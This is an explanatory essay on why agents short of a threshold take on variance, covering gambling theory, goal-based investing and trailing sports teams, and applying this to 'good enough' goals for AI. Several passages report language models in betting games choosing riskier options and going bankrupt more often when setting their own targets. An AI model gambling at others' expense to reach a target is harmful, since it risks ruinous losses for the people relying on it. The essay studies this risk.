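# Risk-taking by agents short of a threshold, and what it implies for threshold goals

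## What a threshold does to the value of risk

An agent that is rewarded only for reaching a set level, and that expects to fall short, can gain from a gamble that loses on average. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a team, a bank, an animal or a computer program. An ice hockey team one goal down in the last minute can swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. It is then more likely to concede a goal than to score one, but losing by two goals is usually no worse than losing by one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) summarises foraging studies as showing that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need, and reliable ones when it is above. A bird that would not survive the night on a steady ration may survive if it tries a variable source.

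The pattern matters for artificial intelligence because one suggestion for making powerful systems safer is to give them a "good enough" target instead of an open-ended goal, in the hope that they would do their job and stop. But if a system with a target still maximizes something, it may take risks whenever it is short of that target, as the hockey team does when it is behind.

### Averages, spreads and utility

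The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. An even chance of 70 or 110 has an expected value of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 110 = 90. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from the expected value, so it measures how widely they scatter. Both outcomes of this gamble are 20 away from 90, so its variance is 400. A guaranteed 95 has zero variance.

Variance is a rough measure of risk, and economists often prefer a stricter idea, the mean-preserving spread, which is a change that makes outcomes more variable but keeps their average the same. For example, adding a coin flip that gains or loses 20 to a sure 95 gives an even chance of 75 or 115, which still averages 95. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for gambles X and Y with the same average. Under the first, Y is riskier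 than X if it has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever X turns out to be. Under the second, Y is riskier if moving probability from the centre to the tails, in one step or many, turns X into Y. Under the third, Y is riskier if every risk averter prefers X to Y.

That last version relies on expected utility, a theory in which each outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility. A risk averter's utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before it, so a loss of 20 from 95 lowers utility more than a gain of 20 raises it. Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that ranking gambles by variance gives different answers, since two gambles can have the same average and some risk averters will still prefer the one with the higher variance.

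A threshold payoff is a reward that depends only on whether an outcome reaches a set level, not on how far above or below that level it falls. As a utility function, it is a step, equal to 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. Its expected value is therefore the probability of reaching the threshold, called the success probability. An agent with this payoff maximizes expected utility by picking the action with the highest success probability, so it is called a probability maximizer.

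Banks sell threshold payoffs as digital options. The textbook chapter *Exotic Derivatives* describes the usual contract, which pays one dollar if the share price is above an agreed level on the final day and nothing otherwise.

### A sure 95 against 70 or 110

Suppose the target is 100, and the agent must choose between a sure 95 and an even chance of 70 or 110. Only the gamble can reach 100, and it does so half the time. An agent that cares only about reaching 100 takes the gamble, even though it yields 5 less on average.

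The gamble can be split into two steps. Moving from a sure 95 to a sure 90 loses 5 but doesn't matter to the agent, since both fall short of the threshold. Replacing the sure 90 with an even chance of 70 or 110 then raises its probability of success from zero to one half, so the added risk is worth a great deal to it.

The payoff puts no limit on how much expected value the agent will give up. The agent would also turn down the sure 95 for a gamble that pays 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise zero, which averages 1.

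If the target drops to 90, the agent takes the sure 95, because the gamble reaches the target only half the time. Its caution can be as extreme as its earlier risk-taking. It would still take the sure 95 over a different gamble with a 99% chance of 1,000 and a 1% chance of 80, which averages 990.8, because that gamble could miss 90.

### Variance helps only if it crosses the line

Roughly, variance helps below the threshold and hurts above it. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (2021), which applies the foraging logic to assigning tasks to robots, argues that if an assignment's expected performance falls short of the requirement, only more variance can raise the probability of success, and if it exceeds the requirement, only less variance can.

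When outcomes follow a bell curve, more variance raises the chance of reaching a threshold if the average is below it and lowers the chance if the average is above it. With a target of 100 and an average of 95, increasing the standard deviation (the square root of variance) from 5 to 20 raises the probability of success from about 16% to about 40%. With an average of 105, the same change lowers it from about 84% to about 60%.

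When the mean is below the target, higher variance can lower the chance of reaching it if the distributions differ in shape. If the target is 100, an even chance of 90 or 100 averages 95, has a variance of 25 and reaches the target half the time. A gamble that gives 85 nine times in ten and 185 once in ten also averages 95. Its variance is 900, but it reaches the target only one time in ten, because much of its upside comes from overshooting the target, which doesn't make reaching it more likely.

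For a given average, an agent that cares only about reaching a threshold has the best chance of success if it lands exactly on the threshold as often as possible and fails very badly the rest of the time. If the target is 100, a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.95 and zero otherwise averages only 95 but succeeds nineteen times in twenty. So an agent that is slightly behind may be drawn to a bet that usually looks safe but is occasionally ruinous. That seems more worrying than a general taste for variance, because an observer who sees only a handful of outcomes will probably see none of the bad ones.

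More generally, Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that an agent whose smooth utility function is neither concave nor convex (convex means each extra unit adds more than the last) will like some mean-preserving spreads and dislike others. A threshold payoff isn't smooth, but its step has the same effect. Replacing a sure 95 with an even chance of 85 or 105 helps an agent with a target of 100, hurts one with a target of 90, and makes no difference to one with a target of 80.

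### Payoffs that keep growing above the line

Like threshold payoffs, many real rewards pay nothing below a trigger level, but they grow with the outcome above it. These are option-like payoffs, and bonuses often work this way. A call option, for example, is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. At expiry it is worth nothing if the share ends below that price, and it gains a dollar for each dollar the share ends above it.

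The table compares the two payoffs for the same choice. Its entries are success probabilities for the threshold payoff and average rewards for the option-like payoff, which gives one unit of reward for each unit above the threshold.

| Payoff and line | Sure 95 | Even chance of 70 or 110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, line at 100 | 0 | 0.5 | gamble |
| Option-like, line at 100 | 0 | 5 | gamble |
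| Threshold, line at 90 | 1 | 0.5 | sure 95 |
| Option-like, line at 90 | 5 | 10 | gamble |
| Threshold, line at 60 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| Option-like, line at 60 | 35 | 30 | sure 95 |

With the line at 100, the two agents act alike, so an observer could not tell which payoff each had. With the line at 90, the agent with the threshold payoff turns cautious, because gambling could drop it below the line. The agent with the option-like payoff is also above the line but gambles anyway, since it collects 20 if the gamble wins and loses only 5 if it fails. The agent with the threshold payoff prefers the losing gamble only when the line is above 95 and no higher than 110, while the agent with the option-like payoff prefers it for any line between 80 and 110.

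An option-like payoff is convex, so a mean-preserving spread can never lower its average, wherever the agent stands. But the effect fades when the line is low enough. With the line at 60, both outcomes of the gamble are above it, so the agent bears the whole loss of 5 and takes the sure 95. Robert Merton's 1973 theory of option prices applied the idea to markets, with the result that a call option's price never falls when the underlying share becomes riskier. Merton had assumed a good deal about how markets value payoffs, and *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* gives an example in which the rule fails for market prices because of this, though it still holds for an agent that averages its own rewards.

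An option-like payoff can arise without being written into a contract. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize total reward and must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent never bears losses beyond its budget, so its reward has a floor. The paper proves that a small budget and little time left push the agent towards risk, and that a long horizon pushes it towards caution, because running out of budget early forfeits all the later rounds.

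The paper's example is a game with a budget of one dollar. A silver coin always pays 1 dollar, and a gold coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal chance, which averages zero. Over three rounds, with debts wiped out, starting with gold yields an expected final wealth of about 6.88 dollars, against 6.50 for starting with silver. The paper also tests five language models on the game. Given time to think, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game, and all five models chose silver when the game ran for ten rounds. When the prompt asked for a fast, intuitive answer, the reasoning models chose silver in the three-round game too. The paper presents these results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

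### The argument in four premises

The worry about threshold goals for AI rests on a chain of four claims:

1. A threshold goal still leaves the agent something to maximize, namely the probability of reaching the threshold.
2. When the agent is below the threshold, maximizing that probability favours variance, even at a cost to the average.
3. People and institutions that are below a threshold behave this way.
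4. An AI system with a threshold goal would behave this way too.

Whether anything is left to maximize depends on how the designer writes the goal. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) discusses agents that are content once their expected utility reaches a set level. A commenter replied that a goal of exceeding a level is the same as maximizing a utility of 1 above it and 0 below. That is true of a threshold payoff but not of Armstrong's agent, which looks at the average. With a target of 90, his agent would accept the sure 95 or the gamble, since both average at least 90, and has no reason to prefer either. An agent that maximizes its probability of reaching 90 would accept only the sure 95.

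Current AI theory contains both kinds of goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one that maximizes its probability of achieving each goal in a given set. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) instead proposes agents that aim for expected totals within an acceptable range, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the options that qualify. Herbert Simon's older rule, satisficing, differs from both because the agent searches until it finds an option that is good enough.

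The claim that maximizing the probability of success favours variance is mostly mathematical, subject to the qualification about lopsided gambles above. It also holds over time. *Reaching Goals by a Deadline* (Browne 1997) showed that an investor who maximizes the chance of reaching a given wealth by a given date should in effect buy a digital option.

How people and institutions behave is a matter for evidence, and the evidence is hard to read because a risky choice below a line has several possible causes:

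- Success probability: the gamble offers the best chance of reaching the line.
- Option-like pay: the decision maker shares in gains above a trigger, and somebody else bears the losses below it.
- Feelings about losses: a person who has lost money finds gambles that could win it all back unusually attractive.
- Concealment: a person hiding a loss bets more in order to erase it before anyone finds out.

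These explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. If an agent moves just above the threshold, a probability maximizer stops gambling, while an agent with an option-like payoff continues. If reaching the threshold no longer brings any reward, a person who hates to finish below it may still gamble to recover the loss. If a colleague checks the books every evening, an agent who gambled to hide a shortfall no longer has that reason to gamble.

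A switch to risk below a target doesn't show that an agent is calculating probabilities, either. Shinriki and colleagues analyse a learning rule that scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against a target. Suppose the target is 0.6. An option that has taken 90% of the trials and averaged 0.5 scores −0.09, and one that has taken 10% of them and averaged 0.4 scores −0.02. The rule picks the second, even though it has done worse so far, because its shortfall is multiplied by a smaller share of trials. Once some option beats the target, the weighting favours options that have been tried more often. The resulting behaviour resembles that of the foraging animals, but the rule never estimates the chance of success.

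There is little direct evidence from AI systems. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play an investment game with a safe exit and three gambles, all of which lost money on average. A prompt inviting the model to set its own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%. It also raised the share of choices going to the most variable gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%, although that gamble had the same expected loss as the least variable one. An instruction to maximize reward had no such effect in this game. Choosing more variance for no gain in the average fits the argument. But the models set the goals themselves and raised them during play in nearly half the games, so they weren't playing for a fixed threshold. Raising a target whenever it gets close is a different problem from gambling to reach a target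 and then stopping. The six models were also either small or have since been surpassed by newer ones.

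## How to maximize the chance of reaching a target

The amount of risk an agent with a threshold payoff will take depends on the odds, how often it can act and how much time it has. Mathematicians have worked out the best policy exactly for several simple cases. In some, the agent stakes everything it has, and in others it makes the smallest bets available.

### One choice between bell curves

Suppose that an outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the target is T. The target lies z = (T − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal outcome lands no more than z standard deviations above its mean. The success probability is then

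P = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

In the earlier example with a target of 100 and a mean of 95, raising σ from 5 to 20 cuts z from 1 to 0.25, so the chance of reaching the target rises. With a mean of 105, the same change moves z from −1 to −0.25, so the chance falls.

The rate at which P changes with σ is φ(z) × (T − μ)/σ², where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Both φ(z) and σ² are always positive, so P rises with σ when μ is below T and falls when μ is above T.

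The formula also determines how much lower a mean the agent will accept for a larger spread, because two actions with the same z are equally good. If the target is 100, an action with a mean of 95 and σ = 5 has z = 1, and so does one with a mean of 80 and σ = 20. The agent would therefore prefer any action with σ = 20 and a mean above 80 to the action with a mean of 95 and σ = 5.

As σ grows, z shrinks towards zero and P approaches 50%, so an agent whose mean stays below the target can't get better than an even chance by increasing spread alone. With lopsided gambles the chance can exceed 50%, and an agent that can act repeatedly can build them out of ordinary ones.

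### Unfavourable games and bold play

A gambler has 20 dollars and needs 40. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins with probability 18/38 and pays as much as the stake. A single bet of 20 dollars therefore succeeds about 47% of the time. The gambler could instead bet one dollar at a time until the money reaches 40 dollars or runs out. The classical formula for the chance of getting from x to N this way is

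(1 − (q/p)^x) / (1 − (q/p)^N),

where p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p is the chance of losing it. With x = 20, N = 40 and q/p = 20/18, the chance is about 11%.

The gap comes from the total amount the gambler stakes. Play ends with 40 dollars or nothing, so the average final amount is 40 times the success probability. The gambler starts with 20 dollars and loses an average of 2/38 of a dollar per dollar staked. Subtracting the average total loss from 20 and dividing the result by 40 therefore gives the success probability. The single bet stakes 20 dollars and loses 1.05 on average, which leaves 18.95 and a 47% chance. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2014) gives a formula for the average length of the one-dollar game, which comes to about 297.6 bets here. Those bets lose 15.66 on average, which leaves 4.34 and an 11% chance.

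Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in their book *How to Gamble If You Must*. If an even-money bet wins less than half the time, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. A bold player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The table gives the chances of reaching 40 dollars from three starting points. In a fair game, the average total staked doesn't affect the chance of success, so all strategies do equally well if the player continues until reaching the target or going broke.

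| Starting money | Bold play at roulette | One-dollar bets at roulette | Any strategy in a fair game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 22% | 3% | 25% |
| 20 dollars | 47% | 11% | 50% |
| 30 dollars | 72% | 34% | 75% |

From 30 dollars, the bold player stakes only 10. If that bet loses, the player stakes the remaining 20. Some traders also double their stake after a loss, to win back losses they have hidden.

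Among strategies that continue until the gambler has 40 dollars or nothing, bold play loses the least on average. The gambler bets only because of the threshold, since keeping the 20 dollars would be worth more on average than any way of betting it.

Bold play is also best in several variants of the game, according to Schweinsberg's *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (2018). These include an unfavourable game whose only bet pays uneven odds, and the even-money game when inflation raises the target after every bet or when the gambler values a late success less than an early one. But bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

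### Favourable games without a deadline

When the odds favour the gambler, each dollar staked adds to expected winnings, so the best strategy is to stake as much as possible in total by making small bets over a long game. Dubins and Savage showed that if a bet wins at least half the time and the smallest stake is one unit, betting one unit at a time is optimal.

Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who wins each bet with probability 3/5 and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. Bold play stakes all 100 dollars at once and succeeds 60% of the time. One-dollar bets almost always succeed but take 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the current money each time, a version of the Kelly strategy, succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average.

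So being below a threshold does not by itself make large gambles attractive. This gambler has only half the target but does best with the smallest bets, because with good odds the total will probably rise over a long enough game.

### A limited number of rounds

A deadline takes that time away. Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backwards from the last round. Let f(i, n) be the best chance of reaching the target with i dollars and n rounds left. Then f(i, n) is the highest value, over all allowed stakes s, of

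(1 − p) × f(i − s, n − 1) + p × f(i + s, n − 1).

Suppose the gambler with 100 dollars, a target of 200 and a 3/5 chance of winning each bet has only three rounds. The best strategy is to stake 50 dollars in each of the first two rounds. Two wins reach 200. After one win and one loss, in either order, the gambler is back at 100 dollars with one round left and must stake everything. The gambler therefore needs to win at least two of three bets, and the chance of that is 64.8%. With one round the chance of reaching the target would be 60%, and with no limit on rounds it would be almost 100%.

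### Browne's theorem

Browne solved the deadline problem for an investor who can trade continuously, in a result published in 1999. The investor has wealth w and must reach a target by a fixed date. Let b be the discounted target, which is the sum that would grow to the target by that date if it sat in a bank. If w is at least b, the investor can leave the money in the bank and be certain of success. If w is below b, the investor can also buy shares, with borrowed money if necessary. The shares' average return exceeds the bank's by some amount, and θ is that amount divided by the shares' volatility (the standard deviation of their yearly return). The best possible chance of success is

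Φ(Φ⁻¹(w/b) + θ√τ),

where τ is the time left in years and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

The ratio w/b is the chance the investor would have in a fair game, as a gambler with 20 dollars and a target of 40 would have a 50% chance. The term θ√τ adds the effect of the shares' extra return over the time left. For example, if w is 90% of b, θ is 0.3 and one year remains, the chance of reaching the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.3) = Φ(1.28 + 0.3), or about 94%. In the other 6% of cases, the investor loses everything.

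Krabichler and Wunsch (2021), in *Hedging Goals*, restate the theorem and connect it to options. The argument assumes a complete market, meaning one in which an investor can reproduce any payoff that depends on share prices by trading. The investor's problem then becomes one of choosing which payoff to buy:

1. Money above the target adds nothing to the chance of success, and neither does money that falls short of it. The investor should therefore aim to finish with exactly the target or with nothing.
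2. The investor can't afford to finish with the target in every market outcome, and so has to choose which outcomes to cover. Because shares earn more than the bank on average, a payoff that arrives when share prices are high costs less, relative to its probability, than one that arrives when they are low.
3. The best plan covers the cheapest outcomes first, starting from the highest share prices and continuing downwards until the money runs out.
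4. The resulting payoff is the target if the share ends above some cutoff price, and nothing otherwise. This is a digital option whose price today equals the investor's wealth.

Suppose that interest is zero and that the share returns 6% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, so θ is 0.3. For an investor who has 90% of the target, the cutoff is about 76% of today's share price. The investor ends the year with exactly the target unless the share falls by more than 24%, which is unlikely but would leave the investor with nothing. Unlike roulette, this bet doesn't lose money on average, because the share's average return is higher than the interest rate.

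### Why the stake grows near the deadline

Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, writes out the trading strategy that achieves Browne's result. At each moment the investor holds shares worth

φ(ν) / (Φ(ν) × σ√τ)

times current wealth, where ν = Φ⁻¹(w/b) and σ is the share's volatility. The average return of the share doesn't appear in this formula, so the investor follows the same plan whether the share is excellent or barely better than the bank. Only the chance of success changes.

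Because √τ is in the denominator, the position grows without limit as the deadline approaches. The table uses the same market as above and assumes that the investor still has only 90% of the target at each point.

| Time left | Best chance of success | Shares held, as a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98.7% | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 91.4% | 3.4 |
| 1 week | 90.7% | 7.0 |
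| 1 trading day | 90.3% | 15.5 |

The gap to the target is about 11% of the investor's wealth, but the share price moves by only about 1.3% on a typical day, so the investor has to magnify those moves with borrowed money to close the gap in a day. As time runs out, the best chance of reaching the target falls towards w/b, the best chance in a fair game. Nielsen notes that under any fixed limit on borrowing, the chance would fall to zero.

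Most investors who follow the plan never reach such positions. The amount they hold in shares shrinks towards zero as their wealth nears either the target or zero, and by the last day most are close to one or the other. Those still in between make the enormous bets.

The plan is also fragile, because it aims at the target exactly and leaves no margin. Krabichler and Wunsch simulated an investor with 70 who wanted 100 in ten years, in a market where the theoretical chance of success was 93%. The success rate dropped to 47% when the investor could adjust the position only once a week, and to 1% when each trade also cost 0.5% of its value. Average final wealth fell much less, from about 93 to 88, so many failures were probably near misses. But with trading costs, at least one run in twenty ended in debt.

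### What happens when depth of loss is free

Large bets are best when the odds are unfavourable, because every extra bet loses money on average. A deadline can make large bets best even at good odds, because small bets don't have time to add up. In both cases, the agent risks ruin only because its payoff is the same for ruin as for a near miss.

In an example from Krabichler and Wunsch, an investor can earn slightly less than the required return in a bank or buy into a start-up that will either do very well or lose most of the money. If the bank falls short by 1%, putting 0.6% of the money into the start-up is enough to reach the target if the start-up succeeds. Putting in all of the money gives the same chance of reaching the target, so an agent with a threshold payoff has no reason to prefer the small stake, even though the small stake would lose almost nothing if the start-up failed.

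Krabichler and Wunsch show that penalizing an investor in proportion to the shortfall doesn't reduce risk-taking, because it leads to exactly the same strategy as maximizing the chance of success. Under this penalty, each unit of final wealth below the target is worth the same in every outcome. The investor therefore buys those units where they are cheapest, in the outcomes with high share prices, and again finishes with either the target or nothing.

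The strategy changes only when the penalty rises faster than the shortfall. In the same market, with a start of 70 and a goal of 100, a proportional penalty leaves the investor with 93 on average and with nothing about 7% of the time. If the penalty is the shortfall raised to the power 1.5, the average drops to 89, but 95% of outcomes are above about 50. With a power of 5, the average is 80 and 95% of outcomes are above 74, which is close to what the money would have grown to in the bank. These investors always finish at least slightly short of 100, because they give up part of the target in good outcomes to keep some money in more of the bad ones, though they still finish with nothing if the share does badly enough.

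Another remedy is a floor that wealth must never fall below. The investor puts enough money in the bank to guarantee the floor and buys a smaller digital option with the rest. For the investor with 90% of the target, θ of 0.3 and a year left, a floor at half the target rules out ruin and reduces the chance of success only from 94% to 87%. A floor at 80% of the target also rules out moderate losses, but reduces the chance to 62%.

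### Limits on stakes

Limiting the size of each stake makes a roulette player more likely to lose everything if they keep playing until they reach their target or run out of money. A player who needs to turn 20 dollars into 40 has at best a 47% chance of success. That falls to 45% if they can stake at most 10 dollars at a time, 40% with a limit of 5 dollars, and 11% with a limit of one dollar. The chance falls because the player bets more money in total. A limit helps only if it also leads the player to stop.

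When each bet is limited, bold play means that the player stakes as much as the limit allows, but no more than is needed to reach the target. Schweinsberg reports a proof that this is the best strategy when the limit is the target divided by a whole number of at least three. When the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, he proves that bold play is not the best strategy at any unfavourable odds. He leaves most other limits open.

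Staking the maximum is not always best. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. Staking 30 and losing leaves 19, and three wins then bring the total to 38, 68 and 98, which is 2 short. Staking 29 and losing leaves 20, and three wins bring it to 40, 70 and 100. If wins are rare enough, needing three wins instead of four after a loss outweighs any advantage of the larger stake.

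For an investor with a deadline, a limit on share holdings keeps the stake from growing extremely large in the last days, but lowers the chance of reaching the target. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (Campbell, Capponi and Parashar, 2026) computes the highest chance of success when share holdings can't exceed 2, 5 or 10 times wealth. As the limit rises, this chance approaches the value given by Browne's formula.

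### Partial credit, impatience and uncertain deadlines

*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the all-or-nothing payoff and the fixed date. Its investor wants to reach a goal as early as possible and gets partial credit for the share reached by the deadline, with each extra unit adding less credit than the last. Under these terms, the position no longer grows without limit as the deadline approaches. For an investor with 60% of the goal, in a market with a 9% average return and 35% volatility, it settles at about 0.6 or 1.5 times wealth near the deadline, depending on the credit rule. At the same volatility, Browne's investor would hold about 6 times wealth with a month left and 13 times with a week left.

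An investor may still take large risks without a deadline. If the investor discounts later success at a constant rate γ, and interest is zero, the best position is a fixed multiple of wealth, μ/σ² + 2γ/μ, where μ is now the share's average return. The second term grows as the average return falls. With a volatility of 35% and γ of 10% a year, the investor holds about 3 times wealth in a share that returns 9% on average, and about 7 times wealth in one that returns 3%. An investor maximizing ordinary expected utility would buy less of the worse share. But an investor with a goal would never reach it by keeping the money in the bank, and with a poor share only a large position can reach it soon.

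In simulations with a ten-year deadline, Liang and colleagues found that more impatient investors more often reached the goal early, but also more often missed it and finished with less than a fifth of the target amount.

An uncertain deadline has much the same effect as impatience. For a goal that could fall due at any moment, with a constant probability λ per year, Campbell and colleagues use the formula (w/b)^(λ/(λ + θ²/2)) for the highest chance of success. The same formula, with γ in place of λ, gives the value of the goal to the impatient investor. Because there is no known last day, the stake does not grow without limit, and the investor holds a constant multiple of wealth in shares. Campbell and colleagues also let the size of the goal be uncertain. This replaces the step at the target with a smooth curve, so maximizing the chance of success becomes ordinary expected utility maximization.

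Their main model is of a household that is saving for retirement and may at any time face an emergency costing about 30,000 dollars. The household's share holdings can't exceed five times its wealth. Even though the date of the emergency is unknown, the best policy is to hold shares at that limit until the household has nearly enough to pay for the emergency, about 29,650 dollars in the high-income case, and then to cut them sharply.

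## Trailing teams at the end of a game

Sport is the simplest real case of a threshold payoff. The deadline is fixed, and a team that gambles and fails bears the loss itself. In the regular season of the National Hockey League (NHL), a team gets two points for a win, one for a loss in overtime and none for a loss in normal time. A trailing team therefore gets nothing unless it ties the game. Goal difference counts only as the last tiebreaker in the standings. Maximizing the chance of success is the right goal here, so sport is a test of whether people pursue that goal when they should.

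### Pulling the goalkeeper

An ice hockey team normally plays with five skaters and a goalkeeper. The coach Art Ross is traditionally credited with the first swap of a goalkeeper for a sixth skater, in 1931, when his Boston Bruins were a goal down with a minute left. They still lost. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses data from the 2015–16 NHL season to estimate how the swap affects scoring. The table gives the estimated chance of a goal in any ten seconds.

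| | Trailing team scores | Opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper in | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalkeeper out | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Over a full minute, the swap lowers the trailing team's expected goal difference by about 0.14 goals, but it raises the team's chance of scoring the next goal within that minute from about 4% to about 10%. The opponent's chance rises from about 4% to about 22%, but conceding another goal hardly matters to a team that is about to lose anyway.

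With more time left, a goal against does matter, because the team still has a chance of drawing level. Let V be that chance, and suppose for simplicity that scoring would raise it to 1 and conceding again would cut it to 0. Over the next ten seconds, the swap adds 1.32 percentage points to the chance of scoring and 3.65 points to the chance of conceding. The swap is worthwhile if 1.32 × (1 − V) is greater than 3.65 × V, that is, if V is below about 27%. For a team one goal down, V falls to that level with a little under five minutes left.

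Asness and Brown solve the full problem by working backwards from the last ten seconds, as in the gambler's problem with a limited number of rounds. They also count comebacks from two goals down, which makes conceding a goal less damaging, and find that a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6:10 left. A team two goals down should do it with 13:00 left and, if it then scores, put the goalkeeper back until 6:10 remains. A team three goals down should pull with 23:40 left, before the last period begins, and a team four down should pull at any time. Asness and Brown admit that the last result stretches their simple model.

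### Why the estimates differ

The first paper on the problem, by Donald Morrison in 1976, compared pulling the goalkeeper now with never pulling. It left out the option of waiting and pulling later, as Beaudoin and Swartz point out in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey* (2010). Morrison and Rita Wheat had corrected the mistake in 1986. On Asness and Brown's scoring rates, a team one goal down with ten minutes left has about a 27% chance of getting the next goal if it never pulls, about 31% if it pulls at once, and about 34% if it waits until six minutes remain. The 1976 comparison would therefore favor pulling at once, even though waiting gives the team a better chance.

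| | One goal down | Two goals down |
|---|---|---|
| Usual NHL practice, 2007–08 | 1:00 | 1:30 |
| Morrison and Wheat | 2:00 to 2:30 | – |
| Beaudoin and Swartz | 3:00 beats 1:00 | 6:00 beats 1:30 |
| Asness and Brown | 6:10 | 13:00 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Morrison and Wheat used data from the 1978–79 season, when teams scored more. In a high-scoring game, a trailing team is more likely to draw level without taking extra risk, so it can wait longer. When Asness and Brown double every scoring rate in their model, the best time to pull the goalie falls to about three minutes before the end, and when they halve every rate it rises to more than twelve. Their model also produces times close to those in another early paper, by Erhan Erkut, when they use his scoring rates.

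Beaudoin and Swartz simulated 150 million games for each of several strategies instead of looking for a single best time to pull the goalkeeper. They used 2007–08 scoring rates and included penalties, which the earlier models left out. A visiting team one goal down with three minutes left earned 0.253 points on average if it pulled its goalkeeper at once, against 0.205 if it followed the usual practice. Their data also showed a side benefit of the extra attacker, since referees called 84 penalties on leading teams and only 44 on trailing teams in 652 minutes of play with one goalkeeper out.

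All of these models use average scoring rates, which leave out things coaches can see, such as who has the puck and where. But that is unlikely to explain a habit of waiting until the last minute. Asness and Brown found that pulling the goalie with one minute left would be about right only if the extra attacker's chance of scoring were 60% lower than it is.

### Underdogs in basketball

A basketball team can change its risk with almost every shot. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) treats each shot as independent, so over many shots the final margin follows a bell curve. The team's chance of winning then depends on its expected margin divided by the margin's standard deviation, as in the normal-distribution formula above.

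In Skinner's main example, a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, and its opponent makes 55% of its two-point shots. If the team takes only three-point shots, it scores 10% less on average, but the variance of its score rises by about 90%. He finds that the switch raises the team's chance of winning once its deficit is more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left.

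With ten possessions left, switching to three-point shots improves a team's chance of winning only if it is more than about four points behind. For a team eight points behind, the switch increases the expected margin of defeat from nine points to ten, but raises the chance of winning from about 2.2% to about 3.1%. For a team two points behind, it lowers the chance from about 25% to about 23%. So a team that is behind and expects to lose can still do best with the safer shot, because the extra variance doesn't make up for the lower average.

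An underdog also benefits from a game with fewer possessions, much as the roulette player does best with as few bets as possible, because the better team's advantage adds up over a long game. Skinner shows that an underdog can gain by holding the ball for the full 24 seconds allowed, even when it is slightly behind, if plenty of time remains. Variance hardly matters when very many possessions remain. Goldman and Rao argue in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* that a team should then maximize points, and that the trailing team should value risk more and more as time runs out.

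A leading team has the opposite incentive. Suppose it fouls a player who makes 55% of his free throws instead of letting the opponents take two-point shots that they make half the time. The foul gives the opponents 1.1 points per possession on average instead of 1.0, but it halves the variance. Skinner finds that, late in the game, this can raise the leader's chance of winning if the lead is large enough. The leader accepts a worse average result in exchange for less variance, as an agent above its threshold would.

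### Do teams and athletes follow the theory?

*Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) used the share of three-point shots to measure risk-taking in the 2007–08 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA). Teams that were behind took more three-point shots. In the vast majority of cases this did not help, and it raised the chance of winning only when the team was a long way behind. That fits Skinner's dividing line, and suggests that teams respond to being behind without working out whether the extra risk is worthwhile. The measure is rough, though, since defenders protecting a lead also influence which shots the trailing team gets.

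Another study of basketball, by René Böheim, Christoph Freudenthaler and Mario Lackner, compared men's and women's teams. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016), men's teams took more risk towards the end of a match when a risky strategy could win it, while women's teams took less. The men's teams did not take more risk when failure would eliminate them from the tournament. An agent that only maximizes its chance of winning would take the same risks whatever the stakes, because the stakes don't change which action is most likely to win.

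In most sports, researchers see only the result, so they can't always tell an athlete who failed under pressure from one who took a gamble. In weightlifting, they can distinguish the two because lifters publicly announce the weight before each attempt. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their total is the sum of their best in each. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 lifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compared each lifter's choices at different ranks within the same competition. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier, since each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

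Lifters announced at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when in first, half the usual increase between attempts. Medals also affected their choices. Lifters in fourth place announced about 0.24 kg more than those in third, and the only larger gap between neighbouring ranks was between first and second. Lifters also announced about 1.2 kg more when the rival above was close and the rival below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less in the reverse case.

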